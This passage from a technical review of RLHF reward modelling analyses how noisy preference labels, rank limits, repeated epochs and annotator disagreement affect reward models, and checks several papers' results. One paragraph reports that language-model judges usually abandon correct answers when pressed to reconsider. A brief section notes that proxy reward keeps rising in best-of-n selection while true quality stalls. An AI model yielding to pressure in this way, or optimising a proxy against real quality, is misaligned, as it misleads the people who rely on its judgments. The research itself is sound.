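Suppose the feature variances in the worked example fall as 1/j². With each method at its best setting, the error is 0.0125 for truncation, about 0.0100 for early stopping and about 0.0097 for ridge. Ridge does best because, with these variances, the weights on the unwhitened features are all equal in size, which suits a uniform penalty. It keeps part of the signal beyond component 16 and partly shrinks the components just before the cutoff.

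The result depends on the variances. If the developers whitened the features first, ridge would shrink every weight by the same proportion. Ridge's best error would then be 0.15, and it would rank answers exactly as the unregularised model does. If the signal lies in components 1,000 to 1,100, ridge and early stopping fail as truncation does, and no setting of either is noticeably better than a constant reward.

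Dhillon and colleagues prove that truncation's error is at most four times that of ridge when both use the same λ, while ridge's error can be any multiple of truncation's. In their example, one direction has high variance and a large weight, and many others have lower variance and no signal. A ridge penalty strong enough to suppress the useless weights also shrinks the useful one. With a variance of 10 in the useful direction and 1 in each of 1,000 useless ones, the best ridge penalty gives about 127 times the error of truncation (my calculation from their formula). The theorem assumes squared loss and known inputs, so it suggests but does not guarantee a similar result for reward models.

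A rank limit therefore has a particular advantage when a few prominent directions contain strong signal and the rest contain only noise. If the signal declines gradually across directions, a ridge penalty or early stopping may well do better.

### When the labels also choose the directions

So far the model has had only k numbers to estimate, because the directions were fixed. If it also learns the directions from the labels, it has more parameters to estimate, which increases the variance.

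Lee and colleagues calculate this effect for a reward that depends on the user. A matrix Θ combines d_x user attributes with d answer features, so without a rank limit the model has d_x·d parameters to estimate. If Θ has rank r, the number falls to (d_x + d)r − r², and their bound on the resulting policy's shortfall in reward improves from about √(d_x·d/n) to about √((d_x + d)r/n). With 20 attributes, 4,096 features and rank 3, the number of parameters falls from 81,920 to 12,339.

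With a single attribute that is the same for everyone, Θ is the weight vector of an ordinary reward head. Its rank is already one, so the formula gives 4,096 parameters with or without the limit (own arithmetic). As shown earlier, a learned projection that feeds a single reward excludes no weight vector, so it doesn't reduce the variance.

The improvement for several attributes depends on the assumption that the true matrix has low rank. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the true matrix had rank 1, 3 or 5, and their method's advantage over unrestricted estimates shrank as the rank rose. They also assume that training starts from an estimate close to the truth, which a large dataset can supply but a small one may not.

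### Steele's three theorems

In LoRA, too, the labels determine the directions. Steele offers three theoretical reasons why it should nevertheless resist wrong labels.

The first is a limit on memorisation. For a weight matrix of size d₁ × d₂ and an update of rank r, Steele argues that once the number of training examples exceeds r(d₁ + d₂ − r), there are label assignments that no such update can reproduce. This is the number of free parameters in a rank-r matrix. The factors B and A hold r(d₁ + d₂) numbers, but r² of them are redundant, because multiplying B by an invertible r × r matrix and A by its inverse leaves the product BA unchanged. The proof assumes that the inputs are in general position, meaning without accidental linear dependencies, and that each example imposes a separate constraint.

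For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 8, the bound is 65,472 examples. HH-RLHF has roughly 160,000 comparisons, so an update to a single matrix couldn't fit every possible labelling. But developers usually adapt many matrices. Four of this size in each of 32 layers make 128, with about 8.4 million degrees of freedom, or more than 50 per comparison. Lowering the rank to one isn't enough, because updates to all 128 matrices would still have about a million degrees of freedom. To get below 160,000 at rank one, developers could adapt at most 19 matrices (own arithmetic, which extends the count from one matrix to several by addition).

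Exceeding the bound doesn't prove that a network can memorise its labels, as Steele acknowledges. Staying below it gives less protection than one might expect, for two reasons. First, the bound concerns matching exact outputs, while fitting a preference label only requires the margin to have the right sign. A linear head with 4,096 weights can't match more than 4,096 arbitrary target margins, but by a classical counting theorem it can usually reproduce about 8,000 random labels. Second, a model can have high error without memorising every label. In the worked example, a head with 4,096 weights trained on 10,000 comparisons is below the bound, yet its error is ten times that of a constant reward.

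Steele's second theorem gives a formula for the best rank. It assumes that the error from approximating the true function with a rank-r update falls as r^(−2α), where a larger α means a more compressible function. The total error is then of the order of

r^(−2α) + rd/n + η·rd/n,

with bias, ordinary variance and an extra term for wrong labels. The best rank is proportional to

(n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2α+1)).

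The first two terms match the calculation for fixed components, apart from the factor d for learned directions. Steele argues for the third term on the grounds that the model uses part of its capacity to fit wrong labels, but does not derive it. At α = 1, raising the flip rate from zero to 50% lowers the formula's best rank by only 13%. The best rank should fall to zero, because binary labels contain no information when half of them are reversed at random.

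The error comes from treating flips as extra variance. When margins are small, flips mainly cause the loss of information described earlier, which multiplies the effective number of comparisons by (1 − 2η)². With this factor in place of 1/(1 + η), a flip rate of 30% lowers the best rank by 46% at α = 1, compared with 8% in Steele's formula, and the best rank goes to zero as η approaches one half (own derivation). In the worked example, the bias falls as 1/k, which corresponds to α = ½, and the same factor explains the drop from 16 components to 6. The theorem's qualitative conclusion still holds, but noise should affect the choice of rank much more than the formula implies.

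The formula also can't give a specific rank, because it leaves out the constants. Steele suggests estimating α from validation performance at different ranks, but a developer who has made those measurements can already see which rank works best. The decomposition is exact only for squared loss, and Steele presents it as qualitative guidance for classification.

The third theorem is about timing. Examples with correct labels share patterns, so their gradients point in similar directions and reinforce one another. Wrong labels pull in scattered directions. Steele concludes that training first learns the shared patterns and turns to individual errors only after a time of the order of

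t* = log(1/η) / (γσ_r),

where γ is the learning rate and σ_r is the r-th largest singular value of a matrix that summarises the gradients from correctly labelled examples. The analysis holds near the start of training, where the network behaves almost linearly, and requires the singular values to be well separated.

The general idea is plausible, and the early-stopping factor above gives a simple version of it. Components with high variance converge first, so if they hold the signal, the model learns it before fitting much noise. But the theorem doesn't show that a low rank helps. Singular values are in decreasing order, so raising r either lowers σ_r or leaves it unchanged, and a lower σ_r makes t* longer. The formula therefore implies that a higher rank would postpone memorisation, whereas Steele claims that a lower rank does. The proof also assumes that noise grows at a rate set by σ_r,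 the singular value of the weakest clean direction, without explaining why scattered errors should grow that fast. Steele does report text-classification experiments in which higher ranks fitted wrong labels sooner, but the theory doesn't predict that result.

### Benign overfitting and the number of parameters

A model can also fit every wrong label and still predict well. Bartlett and colleagues analysed this effect, called benign overfitting, in linear regression in 2020. Steele contrasts it with the protection that limited capacity provides.

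A small change to the example shows how it can happen. Suppose that all the signal lies in 16 features with variance 1, that the representation also contains 10 million irrelevant features with variance 0.00001 each, and that there are still 10,000 comparisons. Gradient descent on squared loss, started from zero, ends at the shortest weight vector that reproduces every label exactly.

Any two comparisons have almost nothing in common in the 10 million weak features, so the model can correct its prediction for one training pair by adjusting the weights on that pair's own combination of weak features, with hardly any effect on other pairs. The 16 strong weights end up about 1% too small, almost as they would under a mild ridge penalty. On a new pair, the memorised errors add about 4n/p to the squared error of the margin, where p is the number of weak features. With n = 10,000 and p = 10 million,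 this is 0.004, and the total error is about 0.010 (own calculation). The model has a thousand parameters for every comparison and fits all the wrong labels, yet it does slightly better than the 16-component model did in the original example, where some of the signal lay outside those components.

The outcome depends on how the variance is distributed. If the irrelevant features were few and strong, the errors would fall in directions that new pairs share. This happens with 4,096 whitened features. It gets worse as the number of features approaches the number of comparisons, where the variance formula for ordinary regression goes to infinity.

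We therefore can't tell from the parameter count alone whether noisy labels will harm a reward model. The 8.4 million degrees of freedom in the LoRA example may be harmless if the network fits the label errors using directions that hardly affect its scores for other answers. A rank limit could even make such a model worse if it removed those directions while training still pushed the model to fit every label, because the model would then have to fit the errors using directions that carry signal.

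## What wrong labels do to reward models in practice

Reward models can memorise their training labels, but the clearest cases come from training on the same comparisons more than once. In a single pass, random wrong labels mostly make the model less confident. How much a rank limit helps prevent memorisation therefore depends partly on how many passes developers make over the data.

### Repeated passes through the data

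*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model of that name, describes reward models that memorised heavily and suffered "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data". An epoch is one pass through the training set. Cohere's developers responded by training in two stages. The first was a single epoch over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, which an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 higher-quality comparisons. The developers moved any of these to the first stage if the ensemble's label contradicted the human annotators' label.

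On the first pass through the data, the network computes its loss on each comparison before training on its label, so it can only do well by using what it has learned from other comparisons. On the second pass, it can also do well by remembering the label it saw for that pair.

In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tracked the accuracy of a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Its accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons rose until about step 4,500 of training and then fell markedly. It fell whether they used the original labels, GPT-4's labels, or only the pairs where the two agreed, so errors in the validation labels can't explain the decline. They also used the average margins of ten reward models to find suspicious training labels. When they reversed the most suspicious 10% before training,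 accuracy stayed stable, which suggests that wrong labels caused much of the decline.

Correct labels can cause overfitting too. On the 500 validation pairs with the largest average margins, GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 95.6% of the time. Yet when Wang and colleagues trained a model only on the 10% of training pairs with the largest margins, its training loss fell unusually fast while its validation loss rose. They concluded in *Secrets of RLHF* that such a model learns surface patterns.

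The ten models were also far from memorising all the labels they had trained on. Their average margin still contradicted about a quarter of those labels.

Not all "fitting to noise" is memorisation. Ordinary training reached a higher peak than the denoised methods on the original validation labels, but not on the two sets cleaned by GPT-4. The researchers attribute the higher peak to fitting noise. No model can predict random slips in comparisons it has never seen, so this noise must have been systematic, coming either from habits the crowdworkers shared or from preferences peculiar to GPT-4.

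Training repeatedly on the same labels doesn't always lead a model to memorise them. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models to predict how strongly people preferred one answer to another, on a seven-level scale. After five epochs on 8,677 unaltered comparisons from HelpSteer2, one model predicted the exact level for 60.2% of the training set but only 29.7% of the test set, so much of what it had learned didn't generalise. But the models fitted the training set less well as the researchers replaced more of its labels with random ones. With every label random, training accuracy barely improved in five epochs, whereas a network that was memorising freely would have fitted those labels too.

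Published training settings make it hard to separate the effect of rank from that of repeated passes over the data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), which includes tests with randomly flipped labels, lists two epochs of LoRA at rank 32 for its 2-billion-parameter base models and one epoch of full fine-tuning for an 8-billion-parameter one. Any difference in results between the two setups could reflect rank, number of epochs or model size.

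### Reversing labels at random

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets and reversed a growing share of the labels. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels are reversed, but their figures suggest some harm at 30%. The models then kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, while random guessing would score 50%. If peak accuracy was 70%, a model that kept 95% of it lost about a sixth of its advantage over chance, and one that kept 78.9% lost about three quarters (own arithmetic).

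As the flip rate rose, predicted probabilities moved towards 50% for every model and dataset, a more consistent change than the one in accuracy. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, nonetheless fell on UltraFeedback from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 at a 30% flip rate. The model trained on the original labels had evidently been overconfident, and the flips reduced that overconfidence.

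Random label flips shrink the fitted margins but don't change their signs, so accuracy falls only when estimation errors are large enough to reverse the sign of a shrunken margin.

Afsharrad and colleagues instead replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels, trained reward models for five epochs and tested them on two benchmarks with unaltered labels. A random draw often leaves the direction of the preference unchanged, so replacing half of the labels reverses only about 21% of all labels and turns another 7% into ties.

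| Labels replaced | Labels reversed (own arithmetic) | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The drop at 25% may be partly due to chance. In a second experiment, the researchers moved labels up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. RewardBench accuracy varied between 80.8% and 84.6% with no clear trend, and was highest in the run where they shifted every label. Differences of three or four points between single runs are therefore weak evidence. The decline at higher rates of random replacement is too large and too regular to dismiss as chance.

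### Swapped choices and shrinking margins

Wu first studied the annotators, in the choice-swapping experiment mentioned earlier. Each participant judged 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the page that then asked for reasons showed the rejected answer as the participant's choice. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. In 21% of cases, they gave reasons that fitted the rejected answer. In 34.5%, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice but didn't report the swap. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to match to either answer.

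These figures show that asking annotators to explain or confirm their choices may not catch recording errors. They don't measure how often preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice. Careless reading of the second page could account for many of the misses, and the design never showed both answers together at that stage, although professional annotation tools often do.

Language models used as judges have a different weakness, a tendency to change their answers under pressure. When Wu calmly told fifteen of them that they had chosen the other answer, nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. But when Wu described their choice correctly and pressed them to reconsider, the median model changed its answer 91.4% of the time.

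Wu then trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF, with flip rates of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. Every run lasted one epoch, and he repeated each condition five times for DeBERTa and three times for Gemma. By his fitted curves, the average margin on held-out pairs halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy was only 0.9 points lower at 10% flips than with no flips, 2.5 lower at 20% and 4.5 lower at 30%, but 17.4 lower at 50%. At 30% flips, DeBERTa had lost about a quarter of its advantage over chance (own arithmetic).

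In an ideal Bradley–Terry fit, a very small margin halves when 25% of labels are flipped, and a margin of 3 halves at about 15% (own calculation). DeBERTa's 16.3% lies in that range. Gemma's margins shrank less than this calculation predicts, perhaps because one epoch isn't enough to converge. Wu suggests that greater capacity makes a model more robust. The comparison can't establish this because the two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, but it doesn't support the idea that a larger model is more vulnerable to wrong labels.

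As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 50%, the share of correct predictions with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing, while the share of wrong predictions with high confidence didn't rise. However, the models' rankings of close pairs often changed. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on unaltered labels. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right (own arithmetic). Some of these differences would also occur between two models trained on the same labels in a different order.

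The models also came to depend more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16 with no labels flipped, 0.22 with 10% or 20% flipped, and 0.29 with 30% flipped. Wu highlights a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but the 0.16 is an ordinary correlation and the 0.39 is a rank correlation, measured with 50% flipped. The ordinary correlation at 50% was 0.15. The rank correlation does show that a model trained on random labels still ranked answers partly by length.

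Wu's most surprising result is that wrong labels do more damage on close pairs than on clear ones. He compared reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins (the close pairs) and on the 30% with the highest (the clear pairs). Errors on close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both networks, while errors on clear pairs left most of it intact. With DeBERTa, errors on close pairs changed the model's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for errors on clear pairs. Wu argues that this is because reward models learn mostly from close pairs.

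The Bradley–Terry model predicts the opposite. If margins are small and normally distributed, the clearest 30% of pairs provide about 78% of the initial push towards the true reward, and the closest 30% provide less than 2% (own calculation). Reversing all the clear pairs should therefore be disastrous, while reversing the close ones should hardly matter. The finding held for both networks, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but it needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. The weaker claim that reward models learn less from datasets full of close pairs has better support. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used small networks and artificial data in which 10 to 80% of pairs had preference probabilities between 40% and 60%. The reward lost by relying on the learned model rose with the share of such pairs.

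Finally, Wu used the models to select answers. For each of 200 prompts, he generated 64 candidates with a separate language model and took the one each reward model scored highest. Selection with the model trained on unaltered labels raised the gold score, which he used to judge quality, by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%. The proxy scores still increased with the number of candidates in every condition, but this would happen even with random scores, because adding candidates can never lower the highest score.

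Wu's gold standard was his own reward model trained on the unaltered labels, so the experiment measures how closely the noisy models agree with that one, including its preference for length and any errors it learned from the original annotators. The experiment also doesn't demonstrate overoptimisation, in which true quality falls as the proxy score rises, because the gold score only stopped improving. It does show that a developer who watches only the proxy score would miss the problem. Wu could detect the noise with statistical tests even when only 10% of the labels were flipped, but these tests require several trained models or one known to be clean.

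### Which damage a rank limit can repair

Across these experiments, wrong labels cause memorisation of individual comparisons, smaller margins, and greater reliance on surface features such as length.

A rank limit could reduce memorisation if it fixes the available directions or restricts changes to the encoder. Training for only one epoch achieves much of the same reduction without extra computation, provided that there are enough comparisons. A limit might still help with one epoch, because each wrong label shifts the weights slightly, and these random shifts change which response the model scores higher in close pairs. This is the variance in the bias–variance argument. None of the flipping experiments described here varied the rank, so they don't show how much of this variance a limit would remove.

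More data don't restore shrunken margins, however. A low-rank model that can represent the true reward converges on the same reduced margins as a full-rank one. If all margins shrink by the same factor, best-of-n still selects the same answers. In reinforcement learning, halving the reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL coefficient β, so a developer could compensate by lowering β. This correction is only approximate, because flipped labels shrink large margins by a bigger factor than small ones.

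A rank limit could increase the reward model's reliance on length. A fixed projection is likely to keep length among its features, as in the earlier two-feature example. Wu's result at 50% flips also suggests this, because those labels contained no information about length, so the ordering probably came from features that the network already had. If noisy labels weaken the evidence for subtler qualities and the projection then removes the features that represent them, the model has fewer features other than length to rely on. The experiments above did not test this directly, but the possibility is a reason to measure length correlation as well as accuracy when choosing a rank.

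### Correcting the labels instead

Developers can also deal with wrong labels in the loss or in the data. Label smoothing replaces each hard label with a probability of 1 − α for the labelled answer. If m is the margin in the labelled direction, the loss becomes

−(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log σ(−m).

The smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of m = log((1 − α)/α), or 2.9 for α = 5%, so no single label can push its margin up without limit. Randomly flipping labels at rate α produces the same loss on average, which helps explain why flipped labels improved calibration in Shen and colleagues' work. Smoothing has this effect without the randomness of real flips.

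However, smoothing does little to reduce the effect of a wrong label on a clear pair. If the model scores the other answer 3 higher, the slope of the ordinary loss is 0.95 and that of the smoothed loss is 0.90. A loss that assumes a 5% flip rate, as Christiano and colleagues' did, has a slope of 0.44 there and only 0.04 when the other answer scores 6 higher (own calculation). With a gap that large, a slip is a much more likely explanation for the label than a real preference. But under this loss, correct labels also have little effect when the model scores the wrong answer much higher.

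Wang and colleagues adjusted each label separately. In one method, they reversed the labels that conflicted most strongly with their ten models' predictions. GPT-4 provides some outside support for this, since its judgments matched the human labels on only 16.4% of the 500 lowest-ranked validation pairs. In another method, LSAM, they converted the average margin into a probability and used it as a soft label for every pair. They then trained policies against the resulting reward models and used GPT-4-turbo to compare these policies with one from ordinary RLHF, on 100 prompts per category.

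On harmful prompts, LSAM won 69 comparisons and lost 7, and label reversal won 66 and lost 10. On requests for help, LSAM won 24 and lost 16, a difference that could easily be chance, and reversal won 20 and lost 20. On MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions, the average score rose from 5.82 to 6.32 with LSAM and to 6.22 with reversal. Not all of this improvement came from handling noise, since a method that only required larger margins on clearer pairs, without correcting any labels, reached 6.11. LSAM's answers on Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, were also about 14% longer than the baseline's, and evaluators often favour longer answers.

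*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelectiveRM, which leaves out suspicious examples. It trains on labels for single answers rather than comparisons. At each step, an algorithm matches labelled answers with the model's current predictions. A match is good if the two answers have similar embeddings and the label agrees with the prediction. The algorithm has to match only a fraction κ of the data, so it can drop the answers that match worst, typically those whose labels conflict with the model's scores for similar answers. The best κ was roughly one minus the share of wrong labels, which developers have to estimate.

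The researchers flipped training labels in three datasets and tested on unaltered ones. Their new reward model reduced mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best existing denoising method came close, with 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. After reinforcement learning with the new reward model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.745 for safety on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, compared with 0.727 after ordinary reward training.

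Pan and colleagues attribute the poor results of ordinary training to memorised noise, but their error figures suggest mainly shrinkage, in which flipped labels pull every predicted probability towards the middle. Memorisation was possible, since they trained a small network on frozen features for up to 600 epochs, with early stopping. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, the ordinary model's predictions missed by 0.273 on average, and the squared error implies that the size of the misses had a standard deviation of only 0.12 (own calculation). Most predictions were therefore moderately wrong, whereas a model that had memorised errors would more likely be nearly right on most answers and badly wrong on a few. An older method that corrects the loss for the flip rate cut the average miss to 0.113 but the squared error only to 0.083. SelectiveRM reduced the squared error much further, so its advantage over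 that method lies mainly in avoiding large mistakes.

All these methods need some way to decide which labels are wrong, and automatic estimates can mislead. Pan and colleagues used a tool called Cleanlab to flag 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF as probably wrong. They counted 321,600 examples, twice the number of comparisons, which suggests that they labelled each chosen answer good and each rejected answer bad. But the better of two poor answers may well be worse than the rejected answer in another pair, so many flagged labels could be correct as comparisons. *CleanRM* (2026), which also works with labels for single answers, uses a few labels known to be clean to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong.

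SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar answers. This is reasonable when wrong labels are random mistakes, but a consistent minority preference also conflicts with the labels of similar answers, so the algorithm would drop it too.

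## When the inconsistency is disagreement between people

Three people can each be consistent and still, together, give labels that no reward model fits. Suppose one ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores agrees with all three majorities, and collecting more labels from the same people wouldn't change those majorities. In a large sample, random labelling errors at a rate below one half can't cause such a cycle, because they don't reverse majorities.

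### Three preferences that do not add up

In the Bradley–Terry model, the margin between two answers equals the log-odds of the preference, log(P/(1 − P)). Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, apply this to a cycle in which each of the three preferences is 2/3. Each one requires a margin of log 2, about 0.69. But margins around a triangle always cancel:

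(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0,

whereas the preferences require a sum of 3 log 2, about 2.08. The best a reward model can do here is to give all three answers the same score and predict 50% for every pair.

In less symmetrical cases the fit does produce a ranking. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this ranking matches the Borda count, which orders answers by their average share of the vote against the others. The ranking can therefore differ from what a majority prefers. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but the fitted reward puts B first because B's average share is 69.5% and A's is 55.5% (own calculation).

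### Embedding loss and agreement cost

The representation φ determines which of these conflicts a reward model can see. If two answers have the same representation, they must get the same reward. Let p̄ be the share of annotators' choices that favour one answer over another, and let p̃ be the average of p̄ over all pairs that look the same through φ. For any reward r computed from φ, Dong and colleagues prove that

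L(r) − L* = E[KL(p̄ ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr))].

L* is the loss of a predictor that knows every pooled preference without having to derive it from scores, and Δr is the margin. The expectations are over pairs of answers, and each KL divergence compares two probabilities for a single choice. The embedding loss, KL(p̄ ‖ p̃), measures what φ discards by merging answers that people treat differently. The agreement cost, KL(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr)), measures how far the remaining preferences are from anything that scores can reproduce. The equation is exact and holds however much people's tastes vary.

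In their example, two yes-or-no features describe the three answers. A has only the first feature, B has only the second, and C has both. A model given both features can distinguish all three answers, so it has no embedding loss but has to fit the whole cycle. A model given only the first feature can't distinguish A from C. One of these beats B two thirds of the time and the other one third, which averages to one half. The averaged preferences contain no cycle, and equal scores fit them perfectly.

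Dong and colleagues stop at this contrast. Calculating the losses shows that the two representations do equally well. The table gives the losses in nats per comparison (own calculation). Both answers are drawn at random from the three, so a third of the draws compare an answer with itself.

| What the model sees | Embedding loss | Lowest agreement cost | Lowest total | Lower bound from the theorem |
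|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.012 |

The coarser representation hides the disagreement without resolving it. Two thirds of people still prefer C to A, and the model still predicts 50%.

The last column comes from the paper's main theorem:

L(r) − L* ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²·P̄.

Here e is the average of (p̄ − p̃)², so it measures embedding loss. P̄ is roughly the probability that three random answers form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a very one-sided preference. The factor ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)) is the margin that corresponds to a majority of 1/2 + δ. As φ becomes finer, e cannot rise and a lower bound on P̄ cannot fall. Dong and colleagues infer that a representation of intermediate fineness may have the lowest loss.

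A lower bound can't establish that. In the example above, the bound is three times as high for one representation as for the other, although the best achievable losses are equal. The paper also replaces P̄ with a lower bound on P̄, which gives a constant minus (3ℓ²/(2δ²) − 2)·e. Since ℓ is always at least 4δ, the coefficient of e is at least 22 (own calculation). This version of the bound therefore never falls as the representation becomes finer, so it has no minimum at an intermediate fineness.

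### Whether an intermediate dimension is best

If a finer representation contains everything in the coarser one, the model can still compute any reward it could have computed before. Refining the representation therefore can't raise the lowest achievable loss on the whole population. If the lowest agreement cost rises, the embedding loss must fall by at least as much. The paper doesn't make this argument, but it follows from the paper's assumption that each representation contains the previous one. An intermediate optimum must therefore come from a restriction on the allowed rewards, imperfect fitting, or a finite sample.

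The theorem covers only rewards that never predict a preference further from 50% than p̃ is for that pair. This condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild, excludes ordinary fits. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and they split evenly between A and C. The usual Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first and C last, with an excess loss of 0.0090 per pair of different answers. Under the restriction, A and C must have equal scores. The best fit then gives all three answers the same score, and the loss rises to 0.0134. If the representation merges B and C, the restriction allows a model to put A slightly ahead of both, and the loss is 0.0101. Merging B and C therefore reduces the loss under the restriction but increases it when all rewards are allowed (own calculation).

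Restricted rewards don't seem to explain the experiments, though. In the synthetic test, several types of annotator shared part of their ranking and differed in a part designed to produce cycles. A binary code described each item, and the model saw only the first d digits. Other experiments used three real datasets, Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot answers), with features from pretrained text encoders. As the dimension grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

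According to the paper's Appendix E, the researchers gave one free score to each group of items with the same code and fitted the scores by gradient descent, with no stated limit on the scores. The researchers also seem to have fitted and evaluated the scores on the same preferences, in which case overfitting couldn't raise the measured loss. Wherever each code extends the previous one, the most likely cause of an upturn in the loss is then imperfect fitting, apart from error in the Monte Carlo estimates for the synthetic data. The learning rate of 0.05 decays over time, and with more groups each score affects fewer pairs and may move more slowly, so training could stop further from the optimum. Starting each finer fit from the coarser solution would test this, because the loss could then rise only if the optimiser made the fit worse.

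Their experiments with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, are even less informative on this point. The researchers held the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group. Nothing adapted to the finer representation, so the total loss could easily go up. The DPO bound also contains an error: it has 8e where the reward-model bound has 2e. Representing a 60% preference as 50% causes an embedding loss of 0.020, but 8e would make the minimum 0.080.

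The theory applies only indirectly to a rank limit. A linear projection to a few dimensions is one of the paper's examples of a nested representation, but real-valued features rarely coincide exactly, so even a one-dimensional projection will normally give every answer a different value. Such a projection merges no answers under the paper's definition, whereas binary codes merge them by design. A sufficiently flexible head could still assign any score to any answer, so to hide a disagreement, a low-rank reward model also needs a head simple enough that it has to treat nearby answers alike.

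A narrow representation can still be the better choice when labels are scarce because, as explained earlier, it reduces variance. That advantage disappears as the sample grows, whether or not people agree.

### When the policy changes the comparisons

Dong and colleagues also consider what happens when developers repeatedly fit a reward and shift the policy towards high-scoring answers. In their model, each round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor ρ proportional to e^(b·r), where b sets the strength of the shift. For a fixed representation, the embedding error then changes by exactly

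Cov[(p̄ − p̃)², ρ(y)·ρ(y′)].

The error grows if the representation fails to capture differences between the answers that become more common. For example, a representation might separate good answers from bad ones but merge two styles of good answer that appeal to different people. As the policy improves, comparisons between these styles make up more of the data. The probability of a cycle changes by a similar covariance over three answers. Fitting the reward does not control the sign of either covariance, so both kinds of loss can increase.

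In a ten-round synthetic run, starting from a representation that didn't distinguish any answers, total excess loss and embedding error increased, while agreement cost rose at some dimensions and fell at others. The paper also proves that the process can settle only when every answer the policy still gives has the same reward. This result depends on each round's update starting from the previous policy. If each round started from a fixed reference policy instead, as with the KL penalty in RLHF, the process could also settle while the policy's answers still had different rewards (own reasoning).

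### Giving each person a mixture of shared rewards

If consistent differences in taste cause the conflict, developers can model them directly. Each user u gets a reward of their own, built from a few rewards that all users share:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · R(x, y), where R has B outputs and w_u holds user u's B weights.

As shown earlier, a learned bottleneck restricts a model with several outputs, such as this one. But with this model, two people can rank A and B in opposite orders without either label counting as an error.

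In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea from recommender systems, which predict a person's tastes from those of other users. They learn a linear map from 4,096 features of a frozen reward model to B shared rewards. Each user's reward is a weighted average of these, with learned weights that are non-negative and sum to one. For a new user, they keep the shared rewards fixed and fit only the weights. They chose B by validation, from values between 2 and 50. With 643 users and B = 10, the model has about 47,000 parameters, compared with 2.6 million for a separate linear head per user (own arithmetic).

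Their published accuracies, averaged over users in the training data and new ones, were well above those of a single shared reward:

| Dataset | One shared reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very different users | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training user | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The users in PersonalLLM are simulated. Each one is a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. PRISM has real participants from 75 countries. Surprisingly, LoRe was as accurate for new PRISM users as for those it had trained on, even though it had fewer than four training examples per user, or about 2,500 in total, to learn at least two shared rewards with 4,096 weights each.

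These numbers now look unreliable. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) report that a bug in LoRe's released preprocessing affected the published accuracies, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers. They retested the method on 200 users from Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy in training and about 61% on held-out comparisons. The pretrained reward model whose features it used scored 64.0% without further training.

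With a single shared reward (rank one), LoRe was 0.4 percentage points below the pretrained model, but with five or more it was 3.2 points below. At rank one, the training set had about 27,000 comparisons for 4,096 parameters, or between six and seven per parameter. At rank five, it had little more than one per parameter (own arithmetic, from the median user). Each user's weights on the shared rewards must sum to one, so LoRe at rank one also gives every user the same reward. The rank limit therefore reduced overfitting partly by removing personalisation.

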